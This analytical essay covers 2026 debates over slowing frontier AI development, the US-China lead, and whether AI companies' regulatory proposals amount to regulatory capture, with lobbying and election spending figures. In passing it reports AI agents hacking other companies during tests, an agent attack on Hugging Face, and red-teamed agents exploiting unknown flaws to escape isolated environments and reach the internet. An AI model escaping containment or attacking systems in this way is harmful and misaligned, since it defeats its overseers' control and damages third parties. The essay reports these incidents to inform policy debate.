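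Disclosure can also help companies slow down together. OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. If each company could see that the others had paused, none would need to fear falling behind. OpenAI decided to publish one measure of its models' progress over time, despite its commercial sensitivity. Evidence about a company's safeguards and speed can support an agreement to slow down, while details of how it trains its models mostly help competitors catch up.

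### Should development slow down?

When Anthropic proposed its transparency framework in July 2025, it said that regulation should not impede innovation or delay AI's benefits. In September 2026 its chief executive wrote that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." On that view, slowing capability growth would be an advantage of a rule.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and progress might soon outrun researchers' ability to understand and control their models. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. It had done little economic damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He rejected the idea that the attack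 was one company's failure. Meta had already reported in August that its model Muse had hacked another company during a test, and six days after the essay, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that the evaluators could check whether the developer kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, the United States and its allies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei said that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His essay linked to a letter on pacing by employees of AI companies.

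In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it, but Amodei and Altman did not, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers could learn plenty from today's models, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

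OpenAI's 11-day pause in September offers some support for this. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it had dealt with these weaknesses before it resumed training. It also disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, whose maintainers then released updated versions. Learning how to train a model that won't try to escape is much harder than finding weaknesses in containment, and nobody knows whether a year or two would be enough.

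Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the September essay but disagreed on who should set the pace. At the end of November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and that each developer show it has adequate safeguards before crossing the next threshold. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would concern whether a developer can still reliably monitor what its model does.

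OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Altman and Brockman did not specify where an agreement should set the first limit, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

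Amodei's second essay, published the same day, instead asks Congress for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, impose the 60-to-90-day waiting period, and let the government block training as well as release when safety has not kept up with capability. Anthropic's June proposal applied its remedies only to deployment. A rule that can stop training could slow capability growth directly, which no transparency law can do.

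President Trump refused to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that frontier developers use, also disagreed with Amodei. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a joint slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model on its own over safety concerns. His example shows that a company can act alone, but OpenAI's complaint about competitive disadvantage suggests that companies with the closest rivals will find this hardest.

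The public seems to favor caution. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but they were not choosing between policies. Someone with that view might want only better testing, or might want all frontier development to end. Politicians can cite the poll to justify supporting a slower pace, but it doesn't measure how much slower voters want development to be or what they would give up for it.

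### Would a slowdown let China catch up?

Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead, and the extra year or two he hopes for would use up all of it.

Amodei proposes lengthening the American lead over China while giving up some of it to slow development. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his conditions: tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American models and chips, slower progress at the American frontier would slow them too. Zvi thinks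 the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if it is judged by whether China would push the frontier forward by itself instead of following. Neither gives a way to measure that dependence, so the size of the lead remains the least well-supported estimate in the debate.

China's government may not welcome a slowdown on these terms. The Global Times, a state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The export controls that would protect the American lead also make an agreement with China harder, because they give Beijing a reason to distrust the offer. In September the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, a much smaller step than agreeing on the pace of AI development.

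Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and since the United States is nowhere near that far ahead, an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. But the first step requires an American government willing to pause, and Trump has refused.

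Others want a halt without such conditions. The Associated Press reports that a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign in early December to stop all frontier development. The campaign is modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. The group's director, Phil Aroneanu, argued that a pause would also give Congress time to write good laws. Development would then stop before lawmakers acted, whereas companies usually keep building while lawmakers gather evidence.

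The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he complained that Amodei only wanted to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he revised that figure to 85 because he thought a 14-day waiting period was very inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, less than a quarter of the shortest extra time that Amodei says would greatly reduce the risk. Amodei did call the waiting period a small first step, and the 60-to-90-day version would add 12 to 18 months over six generations if no research moved forward during the waits. Lifland's lower projections suggest that much of the research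 would continue during them.

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He mentions authoritarian states, the benefits of AI, and his belief that people can build it safely, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, he disagrees with the people who want a halt mainly about China and how to verify an agreement. Otherwise, they disagree about whether anyone knows how to build such systems safely, and Amodei's essay offers much less argument on that question.

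## Do these rules favour the companies that ask for them?

Amodei wants Congress to be able to stop any company, including his own, from training a dangerous model. Critics doubt that AI companies request regulation for the public's sake. Some say the companies exaggerate danger to obtain heavy rules that hurt their competitors. Others say they offer light rules, such as disclosure, to avoid heavier ones or to get rid of state laws. Either would be regulatory capture, but the two strategies would involve different laws and lobbying, so the record can help in judging each charge.

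### The accusation of fear-mongering

In his Paris speech of February 2025, Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In October David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Two weeks earlier, Newsom had signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

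The computer scientist Yann LeCun made a narrower accusation a month later, when Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code for espionage and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. LeCun said companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten people into supporting rules that would disadvantage open models, whose weights anyone can download (The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*). LeCun still worked for Meta, which had released such models, so he had an interest in the outcome too.

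In June 2026 the Commerce Department's directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that LeCun blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and wrote, "One reaps what one sows". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute agreed that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington". But both men condemned the directive. Thierer thought it centralised control over computing, and LeCun compared it to banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

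Their complaint in June differed from Sacks's earlier one. If Anthropic's warnings helped to bring on the directive, they hurt Anthropic and spared its rivals. That would not prove what Anthropic intended, since a scheme to burden rivals can backfire, but it would show that a company that spreads alarm cannot control how officials respond.

Anthropic warns more often than its main competitor, OpenAI. The Financial Times counted words about risk, regulation or restrictions in the two companies' statements during 2026, and found 5 such words in every 1,000 from Anthropic and Amodei, against 0.6 from OpenAI and Altman (Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026)). Either exaggeration or justified worry could produce Anthropic's higher count.

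### How a company can profit from a costly rule

Economists call the mechanism behind the first charge "raising rivals' costs", after a 1983 paper of that name by Steven Salop and David Scheffman. A company can profit from a rule that costs it money, provided the rule costs its competitors more and some of their customers switch.

Suppose a large AI developer has a small rival with $400 million in annual revenue and $20 million in profit. A new law makes every developer spend $30 million a year on monitoring. The rival would lose $10 million a year, so it closes. If half of its revenue moves to the large developer, which keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, the large developer gains $40 million a year, or $10 million after paying for its own monitoring.

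If the rules exempt every company with revenue below $500 million, the rival stays open and keeps its customers, and the large developer loses $30 million. A company that wanted to drive out small competitors would therefore oppose such an exemption.

Costs can also differ between companies of the same size. If a law requires something that one company already does, that company pays almost nothing extra, while a competitor that has never done it must hire people and change how it works. An exemption for small firms does not remove this difference.

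### How a company can profit from a light rule

The second charge relies on a theory of pre-emptive self-regulation, which John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled in 2000. In their model, companies restrain themselves just enough that the public no longer thinks it worth organising and campaigning for a law.

Suppose a company sees a 30% chance of a licensing law that would cost it $1 billion. If supporting a disclosure law that costs it $20 million lowers that chance to 10%, its expected licensing costs fall by $200 million. Supporting the disclosure law then makes financial sense whether or not the company believes its models are dangerous.

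The public may also be better off, since it gets some protection now instead of a 30% chance of more protection later. But it loses if disclosure fails to prevent a disaster that licensing would have prevented.

However, a company that behaves well could still face a strict law because of a competitor's scandal. So it may prefer a light law that binds every company over a voluntary promise of its own. In the United States, it also has reason to want a federal law because that could replace stricter state laws.

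| | If companies want to burden rivals | If companies want to head off stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Thresholds** | Low enough to catch smaller competitors | High, with duties close to what large companies already do |
| **Exemptions** | Few for start-ups or open models | Generous, since they cost the company little and win allies |
| **Lobbying** | Leading companies want costly duties, while smaller ones resist | Leading companies support mild bills, oppose strict ones, and want federal law to override state law |
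| **Who bears the cost** | Mostly competitors | Nobody pays much, and the public keeps the remaining risk |

### Who actually pays?

The thresholds are strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic is trying to burden start-ups. Most duties in the state laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic raised its suggested revenue cut-off fivefold between 2025 and 2026. When Sacks repeated his accusation in August 2026, Amodei answered that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, as Kahn reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026).

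An exemption postpones compliance costs for a company that hopes to grow. Darren Kimura, who runs a firm that sells AI control systems, argued that OpenAI's request to toughen SB 53 could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies if the duties eventually spread to more developers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). OpenAI had made nearly the same argument a year earlier, when it wanted fewer state rules, telling Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often could not.

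Kahn accepts that big companies find compliance easier but does not think this ends competition. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they have to follow many rules. The comparison is imperfect because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. But that difference also weakens the argument that the rules protect big companies from competition. A newcomer that can raise billions of dollars for chips can afford a compliance team, so the cost of computing keeps out far more competitors than the cost of a safety framework does.

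The charge is more persuasive when the rivals put at a disadvantage are other large companies. The state laws borrow heavily from documents that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published, and those two companies' frameworks scored about twice as high as xAI's in Stelling and colleagues' ratings. A law that made every large developer meet the leaders' standard would cost xAI more than Anthropic. But a safety law is supposed to make less careful companies improve. Anthropic would gain a competitive advantage, but that doesn't show whether it asked for the law for that reason.

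Open models raise a harder problem. The Washington Examiner op-ed *Anthropic Armageddon* imagines drug companies designing an approval process so costly that no generic drug could reach the market, and likens this to Anthropic's proposal to let the government block models. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it if a regulator objects, but one that has published the weights cannot get them back. A blocking power would therefore threaten large developers of open models more than it threatens Anthropic. There is a good safety reason for the difference, since a mistake with an open model is permanent. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models while dealing with their particular risks, but he has a commercial interest in how they balance the two.

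Anthropic's position on China best fits the theory that companies ask for rules that favour them. The limits on chip sales and distillation that Amodei supports would burden Chinese developers and reduce Nvidia's sales, while costing Anthropic almost nothing. He defends them on security grounds. In any case, they are trade restrictions, so they provide little evidence about whether disclosure laws serve the same purpose.

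Other large companies have opposed such rules, which is further evidence that the rules don't protect established developers from competition. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, and Musk and Zuckerberg lobbied against even a voluntary testing scheme. If frontier safety laws protected established developers, most of them should have wanted one. These opponents evidently expected the rules to hurt them more than help them.

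### OpenAI's call for national rules

OpenAI's record more closely fits the charge that companies try to head off stricter rules. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom of a "patchwork" of state laws and asked California to harmonise its rules with national standards. Congress had passed no frontier safety law, so following federal practice would have meant relying mainly on voluntary arrangements.

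Thirteen months later the company's position had changed a great deal. On 9 September 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation before it adjourned. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for common tests, independent assessments, stronger security, incident reports and shared measures of how far AI is speeding up its own development. The rules would apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and exempt start-ups and small developers. He also wanted to require developers to warn any organisation whose security a model had circumvented during a test, a duty that would have applied to OpenAI's own attack on Hugging Face.

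Lehane gave AI's growing role in AI research as his main reason for the request. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) also connected it with the company's rogue agents. Both reasons are plausible, but OpenAI may also have been responding to pressure. After the attack, it faced a Senate inquiry, a possible lawsuit in California and a growing number of people who wanted development to stop. The timing fits self-regulation theory, which predicts that companies will make such offers under pressure, but it is also consistent with a sincere change of mind because of the attack.

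The content of OpenAI's request is more revealing than its timing. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that a well-resourced lab already does everything on the list, so OpenAI could comply easily while a smaller company would have to build a department. The exemption answers only part of this objection, because OpenAI's June blueprint, to which Lehane referred Congress, would let a federal body test models but not block them. Lehane wrote that governments should agree on when development must slow or stop, but he didn't say who could order a company to do so.

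His essay's position on state laws is hard to classify. He urged states to keep legislating "until Congress acts", an approach he called reverse federalism, in which states adopt similar laws and Congress then turns them into a national one. He did not ask Congress to override stricter state laws, though "until" implies that states would do less afterwards. He endorsed four California bills, including SB 813 and AB 1405 on auditing, and admitted that OpenAI had not supported some of them before. All four had already passed the legislature, so his endorsement could only affect whether the governor signed them. The Next Web noted that OpenAI said nothing about a Florida proposal that would let the state suspend an AI company and impose criminal penalties.

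Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, without mentioning that it had first lobbied against the bill. A company may support a law once it has passed because opposing it is pointless and complying has turned out to be cheap. But in August 2026 OpenAI went further and asked California to strengthen SB 53 by making developers monitor models during training and testing. It had just started paying for such monitoring itself, so the change would have made its competitors pay too. Kimura thought the request might both protect OpenAI's position and be necessary for safety.

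Anthropic's record fits the second charge in 2025 but not in 2026. It first proposed only disclosure, the mildest rule on offer. By July 2026 it was saying that "transparency alone is insufficient", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group*, and it had already proposed a power to block models, which no one in Congress was seriously considering. A company trying to keep strict rules off the agenda would be unlikely to propose one. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei now wants would also set back the leading developer at least as much as its followers, and Anthropic may well be the leader.

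### Where the money went

Lobbying reports show more about what companies spend than about what they want. From July to September 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million in federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each was a company record. These figures add up to $5.8 million, but POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the total at $7.5 million because the companies use different accounting methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

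The subjects companies lobby on give some clues. Anthropic lobbied on chip exports, children's online safety and a bill to make data-centre developers pay for their electricity. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) lists copyright, safety oversight, cybersecurity tests and antitrust protection for sharing information among OpenAI's subjects. Competitors may need such protection before they can agree on safety standards or a slower pace. But they could also use an agreement to slow down as a way to avoid competing, so Congress would have to limit the protection to safety and let someone outside the industry monitor how companies use it.

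Much more money went into elections. Two networks of political committees, both funded largely by people in the technology industry, fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Prominent backers** | OpenAI president Greg Brockman; the investor Marc Andreessen | Amodei and other AI safety donors |
| **Aim** | Light national rules | Stricter safeguards |
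| **Midterm spending** | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| **Spending on Alex Bores** | $8 million against | $15 million in favour |
| **Candidates elected to Congress** | 41 of 48, many in safe seats | 10 of 17 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published soon after the vote, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The side that wanted stricter rules spent slightly more in this contest, which contradicts the claim by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that favours AI safeguards, that "all of the money" was against regulation. However, the table leaves out personal donations. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, according to *Dems made Big Tech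 a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). AI policy was probably only one of their reasons for giving.

Anthropic gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, the non-profit behind the pro-regulation network. Together, the donations are about seven times what Anthropic reported spending on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic (2026) says neither donation can be used to influence an election. The restriction matters less than it seems, because a group with $40 million for policy advertising can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. By the end of June, the group had raised more than $80 million, of which $20 million came from Anthropic (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)).

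The most expensive race was the Manhattan congressional primary in which Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran and lost. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the networks spent $21.3 million on it, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries. OpenAI says it supported the RAISE Act, yet its president, Brockman, helped fund the campaign against Bores. Many OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million he had planned to give. Although the money was his own, his donations are a reason to watch what OpenAI does when a particular bill comes to a vote.

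UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the networks disagree most about whether a national law should override state ones. This disagreement is the best support for the second charge, since people who had argued for a single national standard were spending millions to defeat the author of a state law before any national standard existed. It is poor support for the first charge, because Public First's money helped to elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws and may well vote for rules that bind Anthropic.

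Anthropic could still gain influence over its future regulators. The network's co-founder, Brad Carson, also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which criticised the FRONTIER Act as too weak. In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, Carson (2026) asks for compulsory incident reports and guaranteed access for auditors, and argues that Amodei's and Altman's voluntary commitments are not enough. His demands go beyond what Anthropic does voluntarily but resemble what it asks Congress for. Lawmakers who hear similar proposals from a company and from advocates whose network it helps to fund should not count them as two independent opinions.

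### Can a self-interested warning be true?

A company can profit from warning about a danger that really exists, so it makes sense to look for evidence the company did not produce. Hugging Face itself reported the attack it suffered, and outsiders investigated it. The GAO's undercover tests did not rely on the companies either. Outside tests of Mythos supported Anthropic's claims only in part. The danger is therefore better established than Sacks's accusation implies, although some claims about particular models may be too strong.

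A company's interests are more likely to distort the remedy it proposes than its warning about the danger. A legislator who starts from a developer's safety framework is working from measures the developer has already accepted. SB 53 even lets companies choose their own danger thresholds, which is the strongest support for the suspicion that the rules are self-serving. The law could suit the companies it covers without raising anyone's costs or blocking a stricter bill.

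Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would be a better test of both companies' motives because its floor preemption would let states set stricter rules than the federal minimum. A developer that mainly wants relief from state rules has little reason to support it.
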